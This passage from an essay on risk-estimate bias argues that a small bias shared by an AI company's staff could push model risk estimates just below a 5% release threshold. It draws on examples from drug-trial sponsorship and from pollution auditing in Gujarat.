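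A vote wouldn't correct a bias that staff share. If unbiased staff would put the risk at 6% on average, with errors in both directions, most would vote against release. A shared shift of 0.17 standard deviations would lower the average to 4.5%, and most would vote for release, even though the typical estimate had changed by only 1.5 percentage points.

A modest bias in drug trials can change which drugs are approved. Oostrom found that sponsorship made a drug 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant improvement, on a base of 24%. She roughly calculates that properly accounting for the bias would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10%.

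Cases near the threshold may also be more common than chance would suggest. In Gujarat, almost three-quarters of the airborne particle readings that auditors reported under the old system were just below the legal limit. An AI company's models could also end up just below the threshold without any dishonesty, if its engineers add safeguards to each one until the estimated risk falls just below 5% and then stop because more would be expensive. If bias had lowered those estimates by 0.17 standard deviations, unbiased staff would have put each model's risk at almost 6.7%, and the company would not have released any of them without more work.
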